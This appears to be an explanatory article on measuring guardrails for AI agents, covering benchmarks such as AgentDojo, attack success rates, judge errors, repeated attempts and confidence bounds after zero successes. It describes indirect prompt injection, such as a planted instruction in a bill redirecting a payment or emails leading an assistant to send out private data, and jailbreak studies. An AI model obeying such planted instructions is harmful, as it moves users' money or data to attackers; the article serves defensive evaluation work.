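# Measuring and reporting guardrails for AI agents: zero attack success, false positives, overhead and complete mitigation

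## What is a guardrail for an AI agent, and how is it tested?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, which are software functions that read email, open files, search the web or move money. A guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, rewrites or blocks the model's inputs or outputs. Much of the research on guardrails concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone inserts instructions into text the model will read to make it act for the attacker. Papers and vendors often report that a guardrail reduces the success rate of these attacks to 0% with little loss of speed or usefulness. The value of such a result depends on where the guardrail is placed in the agent's workflow and what the test counted.

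Rules written into the agent's own prompt are not guardrails under this definition. A developer can tell a model never to pay strangers, and the model will often comply, but nothing enforces the rule. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends using such prompts only as guidance.

### One task, from request to reply

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of simulated workplaces and banks for testing agents. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay the December bill, which is in a text file. The model produces a tool call, consisting of the name of the file-reading tool and the name of the file. The program around the model runs the tool and adds the result, the text of the bill, to everything the model has read so far. The bill lists a car rental at 98.70 and gives an account number, so the model produces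 another call, to the payment tool, with a recipient and an amount. The payment tool returns a confirmation, and the model writes its reply to the user.

Whoever wrote the bill wrote part of the model's input. If the file also contains an instruction to send money somewhere else, the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request, with no formal marker to tell the two apart. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text where the agent will find it and never talks to the agent. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the problem to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The damage occurs in the next step, when the model produces a payment call that the user never asked for.

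An input guardrail can sit between the file-reading tool and the model and check the bill before the model reads it. An output guardrail can sit between the model and the payment tool and check the payment before any money moves. Developers can also check the user's first message and the final reply in the same ways.

A guardrail in either position has trouble with the bill. The user never named the payee's account, which appears only in the untrusted file. An output guardrail that permits payments only to accounts in the user's request would therefore block the honest payment as well as the theft. If a fraudster had only changed the account number on the bill, an input guardrail that looks for planted instructions would find none. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats such false data as a separate attack route. The survey also describes three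 routes that a guardrail on tool results does not cover: instructions hidden in tool descriptions, instructions stored in the agent's long-term memory, and direct injection, where the attacker controls part of the user's message.

### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrails are fixed rules on tool calls. *Agentao* (2026) describes agent software in which a function takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the active permissions, then allows the call, asks for confirmation or denies it. Some hard safety checks run before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission cannot cancel them. Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but they take little account of the task. A rule that requires confirmation of every payment will also apply to the car rental, and a user who has already approved many legitimate payments may not read the next request closely.

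Small trained classifiers label a piece of text as an injection or as harmless. Many are fine-tuned versions of encoder models such as DeBERTa, which sort text rather than generate it. Their quality varies widely, even for the same classifier on different kinds of document. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a comparison on Mozilla.ai's blog, found that the classifier Sentinel caught 82% of the instructions planted in emails but 2% of those planted in tables, while another, PIGuard, caught 96% and 94%. What happens after a detection is a separate design choice. The classifier that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on tool results aborts the whole task, so one false alarm on the bill leaves it unpaid.

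A developer can also ask a second language model. Used as a judge, it returns a verdict on a text or a proposed call; *StepGuard* (2026), for instance, places a trained guard model just before each tool runs. Used as a sanitizer, it returns a cleaned version of the text. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built one guardrail of this sort for each side of the agent. Their Minimizer is an output guardrail. It receives the user's task, the description of the tool and the arguments that the agent wants to send, and strips out information that the tool does not need. Their Sanitizer is an input guardrail. It receives the user's task and the tool's result, and writes the result out again without anything that looks like an injection; the agent sees only this new version. (The paper names the two from the tool's point of view, so its "Tool-Output Firewall" is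 the check on the agent's input.)

Language models used as guardrails can weigh context that fixed rules don't cover, but they are less consistent. When Mozilla.ai ran a small judge model three times over the same function calls, agreement between runs came to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge was not built for function calls, so this result is stronger evidence against using such models off the shelf than against the whole approach. A guardrail model also reads the attacker's text, which can manipulate it as it does the agent's model.

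Policy engines are as consistent as fixed rules, but they enforce more detailed policies, which often differ from task to task. In *Progent* (2025), a policy is a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. The engine blocks any call that matches no rule. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of an office agent that may pay at most $5,000, and only to a vendor on file. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also records which messages and tool results influenced a proposed call, so a rule can block a call because of where its contents came from.

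With a policy engine, most of the difficulty is in writing the policy. Progent and *Trident* both have a language model write part of it, while *NOMOS* (2026) compiles it from an organisation's written rules. A policy can't stop an attack that uses only actions the policy allows. In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's, so a policy that only listed the permitted tools would let those attacks through.

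### When the guardrail itself breaks

A guardrail can time out, crash or return output that the surrounding program cannot read. When this happens, a fail-open guardrail lets the content through and a fail-closed guardrail blocks it. The Sanitizer, for example, is prompted to answer in a fixed machine-readable format. If its answer is malformed, a fail-open version would give the agent the original bill, including the injection. A fail-closed version would give the agent nothing, so the bill would go unpaid.

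The choice between failing open and failing closed can distort test results. A fail-closed guardrail that breaks often will block many attacks by accident, which makes its detection look better than it is. A fail-open guardrail can do well in a lightly loaded test but let everything through when its checks time out on a busy server. Progent's default of blocking unmatched calls is different from failing closed, because the engine is working normally and has decided to block the call.

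### How a test works

An AgentDojo test pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. Each simulated environment contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly control the text, such as the body of an email or the contents of a web page. The benchmark looks up which tools the user's task requires and inserts the attack into the placeholders in those tools' results, so that the agent encounters it. After the run, one piece of code checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal. Both inspect the state of the environment, such as whether an email was sent or money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language-model judge because a strong injection might hijack the judge too.

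The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks in four suites, and paired each user task with every injection task in its suite. This gave 40 × 6 pairs in Workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in Travel and 16 × 9 in Banking, for 629 in all. Later versions are larger. Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949 pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives "over 900". That paper also notes that AgentDojo can run an injection task alone, as though the user had asked for it. This is a useful control because it shows whether the agent can do the task at all. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example to compare 13 models in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026).

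Guardrail papers regularly use three other benchmarks. One is *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. Of the attacker instructions, 30 do direct harm and 32 steal data. *InjecAgent* simulates the tool results, starts each test just after the agent receives the planted text, and doesn't measure whether the user's task gets done. Its main score excludes runs in which the agent's output was invalid.

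*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with 10 scenarios, 400 tasks and more than 400 tools. Its attacks include direct and indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory and backdoors in the system prompt. An attack succeeds when the agent calls the attacker's tools.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can serve a customer while following a company's written policy. A language model plays the customer in 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and the score depends mainly on whether the final database matches the correct one. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a successor adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. τ-bench contains no attacks, so guardrail researchers have to add them.

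Most results from these benchmarks are one of three rates. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack tests in which the agent meets the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes during an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed only if the attack also leaves no side effects, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues count any task the agent solves.

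Recall and the false positive rate describe the guardrail by itself. Recall is the share of attacks that it detects, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks or alters. PIGuard's recall on emails was 96%, but only 79% of the items it flagged were attacks. The test had 11,250 attacks and 11,248 harmless prompts, so PIGuard must have flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. ASR can be lower than the share of attacks the guardrail misses, because the agent may ignore some of them. If a guardrail misses 10% of attacks and the agent obeys half of those, the ASR is 5%.

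### Reading a published result

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report the following percentages for AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent. For the four defenses marked with an asterisk, they reprint published figures because they could not fully reproduce them.

| Defense | What it does | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.02 | 50.01 | 57.69 |
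| Injection detector | classifier on tool results | 41.49 | 21.14 | 7.95 |
| Repeat prompt | repeats the user's request after each tool result | 85.53 | 67.25 | 27.82 |
| Spotlighting | puts special marks around tool results | 71.66 | 55.64 | 41.65 |
| Tool filter | picks the permitted tools before reading any data | 73.13 | 56.28 | 6.84 |
| Melon* | re-runs the agent's steps to expose injections | 68.04 | 32.91 | 0.95 |
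| Melon-Aug* | variant of Melon | 76.29 | 52.46 | 1.27 |
| PromptArmor* | language model finds and deletes injections | not given | 68.68 | 0.47 |
| CaMeL* | restricted interpreter with security policies | 53.60 | 54.50 | 0.00 |
| Minimizer | rewrites tool arguments | 70.01 | 50.03 | 18.15 |
| Sanitizer | rewrites tool results | 74.09 | 69.15 | 0.00 |
| Both | Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.41 | 58.59 | 0.00 |

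With no defense, the agent completes 83% of its tasks when there is no attack and 50% under attack, and the attacker succeeds 58% of the time. The last two figures add up to more than 100%. If they come from the same runs, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 7.7% of cases, which the stricter definition of utility under attack would rule out.

A low ASR alone does not show that a guardrail is useful. The detector cuts the ASR to 8% but also halves benign utility, and a guardrail that blocked everything would score 0 in all three columns. Repeating the prompt and spotlighting leave the user's work largely intact, but both depend on the agent's model responding to them as intended, and many attacks still succeed. The tool filter is much better at stopping attacks, even though it doesn't check content, largely because many user tasks only need to read data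 while the attacker needs to send or change something.

CaMeL reduces attack success to zero, with benign utility of about 54%. With the Minimizer, which mostly helps against attempts to smuggle out private data, 18% of attacks still succeed. The Sanitizer also reduces attack success to zero and keeps benign utility at 74%, about nine points below the undefended agent, though the paper's margins for those two utility figures (±5.75 and ±5.33) overlap. Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer does not improve security here and lowers benign utility by another 16 points.

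The comparison with the undefended agent is less reliable than it seems, because the table's first row appears to mix results from two papers. The 50.01 and 57.69 match the 2024 results of Debenedetti and colleagues, which used an earlier release of GPT-4o and a smaller set of cases. The margins printed beside them match the appendix of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, where the undefended agent has a utility under attack of 60.87 and an attack success rate of 34.22 against a variant of the attack that uses knowledge of the agent's tools.

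In the same appendix, the Sanitizer scores 67.68 on benign utility, 67.99 on utility under attack and 0.01 on ASR. These attacks are nearly eliminated in both sets of results, but in the appendix benign utility falls by 15 points instead of 9, and utility under attack rises by only 7 points instead of 19.

Even with clean baselines, a reader of the Sanitizer's row would not know:

- whether the benchmark counts the right events as successful attacks. On Agent Security Bench, which scores any call to an attacker's tool, the same Sanitizer let the ASR reach 16.33%;
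- how high the true success rate could be when a test of this size finds no successes;
- what happens when the attacker knows about the Sanitizer and revises the attack, as the same paper's stronger attacks do with some success;
- which harmless content the Sanitizer removed, and how much of the lost utility that explains;
- how much time and computing it takes to run a second language model over every tool result;
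- whether an attacker could reach the payment tool by a path that the Sanitizer never sees, such as stored memory;
- which model versions, attack settings and baseline runs lie behind each figure.

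## What counts as a successful attack?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on four choices: the attacker's goal, the set of attacks tested, the number of attempts at each attack, and the judge (a person, a piece of code or another language model) that decides how each run ended. Suppose the December bill now contains a planted instruction to send money to a stranger. An evaluator could record a success as soon as the agent calls the payment tool, only if the call contains the stranger's account number, or only if the money moves. The same recorded runs can give an ASR of 1% or 20% if one of the four choices changes.

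### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare two ASRs. Their examples are jailbreaks, attacks that get a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse, but the argument also applies to agents. It starts from the statistical distinction between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. Suppose 65% of trial patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the old one. To conclude that the new drug is better, we have to infer from these patients how others would do. Likewise, an ASR describes one set of runs, and to conclude that guardrail A is safer than guardrail B, we have to infer from those runs how likely attacks are to succeed against each.

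That likelihood has no definite value until someone specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and what knowledge and resources the attackers have. Two ASRs are then comparable if the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each ASR measures its quantity accurately, which is measurement validity. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails the first condition, however large the trial. Running more tests reduces the random error that a confidence bound describes, but it doesn't correct a failure of either condition.

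Tests can differ and still allow a fair comparison. Comparing toxic speech in English and French, for example, requires different test sentences and a common definition of toxic speech. Using the same test is also not enough to make a comparison fair, because a benchmark is useless for comparing two versions of a model if the developers trained the newer one on it.

An attack success rate can be misleading if the attack goals are poorly chosen. One widely cited jailbreak study reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for ten "harmful" requests about political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these requests against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that a full answer would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Much of the reported success may therefore come from models answering requests that the policy allowed.

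Attacks on agents also differ in how much damage they do. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, against five injected goals in AgentDojo. These ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but far more often for some goals than others, and the average gives the email the same weight as the ransom.

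The choice of attack texts matters at least as much. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes four kinds of attack that work through the web page, such as pop-ups. The model GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with each of these kinds in at most 5.4% of tests, but direct prompt injection succeeded against it 32.5% of the time. Its overall ASR therefore depends largely on how many attacks of each kind the benchmark contains.

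Attacks written by people can succeed far more often than those in standard benchmarks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected 208,095 distinct attack texts in a public contest and replayed attacks from it on models that had not been in the contest. The same models had much lower attack success rates on earlier agent benchmarks. GPT-5 went from at most 0.2% to 22.8%, and Meta SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist injections, went from under 5% to 32%. When a guardrail paper reports 0% on one benchmark's template attacks, the result shows only that the guardrail stopped those attacks.

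### How many attempts the attacker gets

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
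|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Many papers count a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds, but they don't always allow the same number of attempts for each attack they compare. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak and 0.31 for an established one, but the new jailbreak was given 392 responses per request and the established one only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

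Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. An earlier evaluation of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 requests, had reported a success rate of 31% for plain requests sent once and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, which had around 50 tries per request. They sent the same plain requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes the model's output unusually random. Their judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree in most cases. Still, repetition could account for most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over plain requests.

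Changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the same model. When the first could generate up to 25 responses and the second only one, the first had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%. When each could generate up to five, the rates were 16% and 66%. The second comparison also gave the first attack fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

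Using a published single-attempt ASR as p in the formula usually gives the wrong answer, because p differs from one case to the next. Suppose two agents both have a single-attempt ASR of 20%. Each attack on the first agent has a 20% chance of working on any attempt, so after 50 attempts practically all of them have succeeded at least once. On the second agent, a fifth of the attacks always work and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 20% no matter how many attempts are made.

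CAISI saw the effect in a real agent when its staff tried the attacks for the five goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance each time, the formula would predict a rate of almost exactly 100%. Some attacks must have succeeded almost at once while others failed nearly every time. If one attack in five never works, repetition can't raise the average above 80%. Researchers therefore have to repeat the attacks to learn how often a persistent attacker succeeds, because they can't calculate that from the average for single attempts.

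A guardrail that uses a fixed rule or a small classifier returns the same result for the same text every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked email. But a guardrail that uses a language model may return different results for the same text, so it might block an email 49 times and let the fiftieth copy through. Two guardrails with the same single-attempt ASR can therefore differ considerably in how well they protect an inbox that anyone can write to.

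### What the judge gets wrong

Suppose that a share a of the attack runs truly succeed. The judge recognises some proportion of these, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly marks some proportion of the failed runs as successes, its false positive rate (FPR). Both rates describe the judge and have nothing to do with how well the guardrail detects attacks. On average, the reported figure will be:

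expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

A judge can exaggerate a guardrail's benefit if both tend to miss the same attacks. For example, a judge might detect 60% of successful attacks and raise a false alarm on 1% of failed ones. If 20% of attacks on an unguarded agent succeed, the judge will report an ASR of 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80, or 12.8%. A guardrail might then cut the true rate to 5%. The attacks that get past it are likely to resemble ordinary work, so the judge may miss more of them. If it detects only 20% of them, it will report 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 2%. The true rate fell by a factor of four, but the reported rate fell by a factor of more than six. A judge that detects no successes and raises no false alarms will report an ASR of zero whatever the agent did.

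A single accuracy figure for the judge is not enough, because a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different attack success rates when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. These figures are consistent with a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. They therefore recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

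Real judges can be much worse than this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a group of automated judges that misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, and it was the best of the candidates. With those rates, the formula gives a score of 37.9% to a system with no unsafe responses and 42.5% to a system whose responses are unsafe 10% of the time. The paper advises against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise and instead grades systems against a common reference, which removes some of the shared error.

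Those judges read chat responses, where harm is partly a matter of interpretation. Judging agents seems to be easier, because a judge can check whether something happened. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) compared samples of its two judges' verdicts with the record of what the agent did and agreed with 94% and 98% of them. In every error, the judge had marked an attack as successful although the required effect never occurred. The judges therefore overstated the ASR in those samples, which makes a guardrail look worse than it is.

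Nguyen and colleagues found that judges can score the same attack very differently. They tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models and scored the results with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier and a language model following written criteria. One family of translation-based attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0% by the phrase search, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. It ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the language model. When the team examined 50 final responses from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English, with neither a refusal nor harmful help. The classifier was stricter than the language model on another attack, giving it an ASR of 0% compared with 37.3%, so it was not simply the more lenient judge.

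Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, then after 50 attempts it will have wrongly reported a success for about 40% of the goals that the attack never achieved. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, and the share with at least one reported success was 100%, 80% or 50% depending on the judge. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from repetition could be judge error, particularly at a setting that produces a lot of incoherent text.

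*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) proposes multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the probability that a response it flags is a real success. In the case the paper examines, the attack that had looked strongest was the weakest after this correction. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

Code that inspects the outcome avoids many of these problems. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an independent check looks for the result the attacker wanted, and the guardrail's alerts don't affect the score. An attack that the guardrail detects after the damage is done still counts as a success. This is the right rule, because counting every alert as a failed attack would measure detection rather than prevention.

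Code can still check for the wrong thing. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever the arguments. An agent that ignored the planted instruction and ran the user's own database query therefore counted as hijacked. When Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs by tool name alone, 21.7% counted as successful attacks. The rate for the same runs fell to 1.2% when a success also required the attacker's arguments, such as the attacker's email address. In the bill task, the user and the thief need the same payment tool, so scoring by name would count every honest payment as a theft.

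### How far the attack has to get

An injection usually has to pass several stages before anyone is harmed. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that summarised a user's inbox and answered questions about it. An attack succeeded only if the assistant's search retrieved the email, the guardrail missed it, and the model called the email-sending tool with the right recipient and content. The organisers recorded every stage, including what the model did with emails that the guardrail detected. The main phase drew about 371,000 submissions, of which the assistant retrieved 362,000.

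| Stage reached | Guardrail missed the email | Guardrail detected the email |
|---|---|---|
| All such emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

The same submissions give three attack success rates (ASRs), depending on what counts as success. About 11% of submissions triggered the tool call. About 6.6% triggered it with the right recipient and content, whether or not a guardrail detected them, and only 0.8% did so undetected. The 11% figure is the wrong one for a guardrail report because it ignores the guardrail, but it gives some idea of how often the model would misbehave without one.

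The stages also affect one another. The model called the tool for 19% of the detected emails and 4% of the undetected ones. More explicit emails were more likely to make the model act, but they were also easier to detect. Measuring the guardrail's miss rate and how often the agent obeys in separate tests, then multiplying the two, would therefore be a mistake, because they are not independent. Multiplying the overall share of emails that escaped detection by the overall share that achieved the full goal would give about 3%, roughly four times the true figure.

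The 0.8% has its own weakness because it counts submissions. Teams sent hundreds of failed drafts while they worked out an approach, and each one lowered the rate. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to count the share of teams that eventually solved a level. On one level, the attack had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, 60% of the teams that tried this level got past the text classifier, 32% got past a language-model judge, and 17% got past all the defenses combined. A security manager would probably make different decisions after hearing "one team in six" than after hearing "under 1%".

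Partial success is also worth reporting, as long as it isn't confused with the ASR. In *ANGLER*, pop-up attacks lured the agent 52.4% of the time across models but achieved their goal 17.1% of the time. In the other runs where the agent was lured, it still followed the attacker's lead for a while, perhaps to pages with further attacks. The judge in *LivePI* (2026) assesses separately whether the agent took steps towards the attacker's aim and whether it achieved that aim. Partial success is its own class, so readers can use whichever figure suits their question.

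### Agents too weak to hijack

An agent that follows the attacker's instructions but fails to complete the task has the same ASR as one that refuses. *WASP*, another benchmark for web agents, calls this "security by incompetence." Attacks in its tests partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents that operate a computer through its screen attempted the attacker's goal, as well as how often they achieved it. GPT-4o attempted it in 92% of cases and succeeded in 66%. On a simulated web forum, where the goal was to steal files and post them, it tried in 88% of cases and never succeeded. The attack success rate of 0% in that test largely reflects GPT-4o's poor file handling in 2025 and is not evidence that it resists attacks.

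Some attacks fail because the agent never finds the planted text. Liao and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50 of their most dangerous cases. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time when they placed the agent directly in front of the planted text, and 50% of the time when it had to find its own way there from the start of the task.

| Agent's model | Never reached the injection | Ignored it | Tried and failed | Detected it | Attack succeeded |
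|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

The first and last rows have the same ASR for opposite reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly got lost or failed to carry out the attack. Opus 4.5 was competent enough to complete it, and its ASR rose to 83%. Opus 4.6 reached the injection every time and recognised it in half the cases, so its 50% is the only one of the three ASRs that reflects any defense. Someone who saw only the ASRs would wrongly conclude that the models' defenses got much worse and then returned to their earlier level.

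Results from late 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests coding agents that act on the physical world. The ASR for GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 75% at medium and 94% at high, and no model refused anything at any setting. The percentages fit totals of about 35 cases, so the rise from low to medium may be a single case. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) ran 44 web attacks through Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, and 38 to 40 of them worked, depending on the agent. The agents differed because they made errors in carrying out the steps, and similar errors spoiled their legitimate tasks.

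A guardrail can create the same illusion by leaving a capable agent unable to do much for anyone, including an attacker. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added attacks to τ-bench, a classifier on tool results cut the ASR from 56% to 0%. It also cut the share of customer tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 52% to 7%.

Evaluators can catch this by reporting benign utility beside the ASR, recording attempts as well as completions, or running the attacker's task alone, as AgentDojo allows. Shaw started with ten trivial tool-use tasks, and one small model failed all ten because it could not produce a valid tool call. Shaw lists the model's security as "unmeasurable rather than secure", which is better than reporting an ASR of 0%.

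### Faults in the benchmarks

A flawed benchmark can inflate the ASR. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found this problem in Agent Security Bench. In each test, the agent split the user's request into two parts and picked tools for each, and the benchmark then added an attack tool to the selection whether or not the agent had picked it. Any use of that tool counted as a successful attack, so the benchmark itself caused many of the successes. When they let the agent choose freely from the full set of tools, including the attack tools, the ASR of an undefended GPT-4o agent fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

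The Sanitizer's ASR of 16.33% on the original benchmark is higher than the undefended agent's rate on the corrected version, though it looked like a large improvement on the undefended agent's original rate. Most of that apparent improvement was an artefact of the original version, and any guardrail can lower ASR by much less on the corrected one.

Agent Security Bench's utility score also had problems. The tools returned fixed outputs regardless of the input, and the score depended only on whether the agent had called the expected tools. Some models got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step.

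In AgentDojo, the faults mostly affected utility under attack. Some injections replaced text that the user's task depended on, such as the items and amounts in a bill. The agent then couldn't pay the bill correctly even if it ignored the attacker, and no guardrail could restore the missing amounts. Some checks were also too strict. In one task, the agent must send a summary to a colleague, and the check required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent the right summary and a second message failed. Fixing both kinds of fault raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%.

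The second fix is harder to justify than the first. An amount missing from a bill is plainly a bug, but utility under attack in AgentDojo is meant to exclude runs in which the attack left side effects, and an extra message may count as a side effect. Part of the 11-point rise may therefore reflect a change in the metric's meaning, so a paper that uses the revised benchmark should not compare its figures with older ones.

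Shaw found a fault that is harder to notice, because nothing looks wrong in the output. The audited benchmark inserted an attack only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. For 39 of its 43 attacks the field didn't match, so the agent never saw them, and the benchmark counted the runs as attack tests anyway. Together with scoring by tool name, this had given the small model Llama 3.1 8B an ASR of 62.8%. In Shaw's corrected version the model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 tests and obeyed it in none. (The attacks were fixed and fairly subtle, and Shaw warns against calling the model safe.)

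Here the errors made an agent look vulnerable. With a stricter scoring rule, the same delivery failure would make a guardrail look more effective than it is, because an attack that never arrives looks the same as one the guardrail stopped. Shaw's software does not start a test unless it can place the attack somewhere the agent will read while doing the user's task, and it saves every tool call with its arguments so that others can rescore the runs.

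## What does zero successes in a test show?

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that no attack in AgentDojo, which has 949 test pairs by their count, got past their Sanitizer. A guardrail that lets through one attack in a thousand would produce the same result by chance about 39% of the time. A result of zero is therefore informative only with an upper confidence bound, the highest true success rate compatible with the test.

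### The bound after zero successes

Suppose each attack succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. All n attacks then fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 10%, a run of 20 attacks has no successes 12% of the time, so a clean run of 20 is weak evidence against a true rate of 10%. At p = 20% it happens only 1% of the time. The 95% upper bound lies between the two, at the rate that would give a clean run exactly 5% of the time:

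(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attacks, the bound is 13.9%. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Tests with no successes | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 19 | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
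| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 299 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 949 | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests. A single success in 299 tests raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The 95% means that if many evaluators ran tests of this size and calculated the bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true rate. It doesn't mean that this guardrail's true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for auditing a detector of AI-written text, and requires the auditor to fix the number of tests before seeing any results. Guardrail developers can easily break this condition. A team that patches its guardrail after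 every successful attack and reruns the same attacks will eventually reach zero, regardless of how the guardrail does on new ones.

The rule of three is best known from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 article by Louis. In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, radiologists gave a new contrast agent to 167 patients and none had a serious reaction. The old agent caused one in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would get through 167 patients without a serious reaction 78% of the time, so the perfect record is almost no evidence about which is safer. *Probability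 of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero for new operations.

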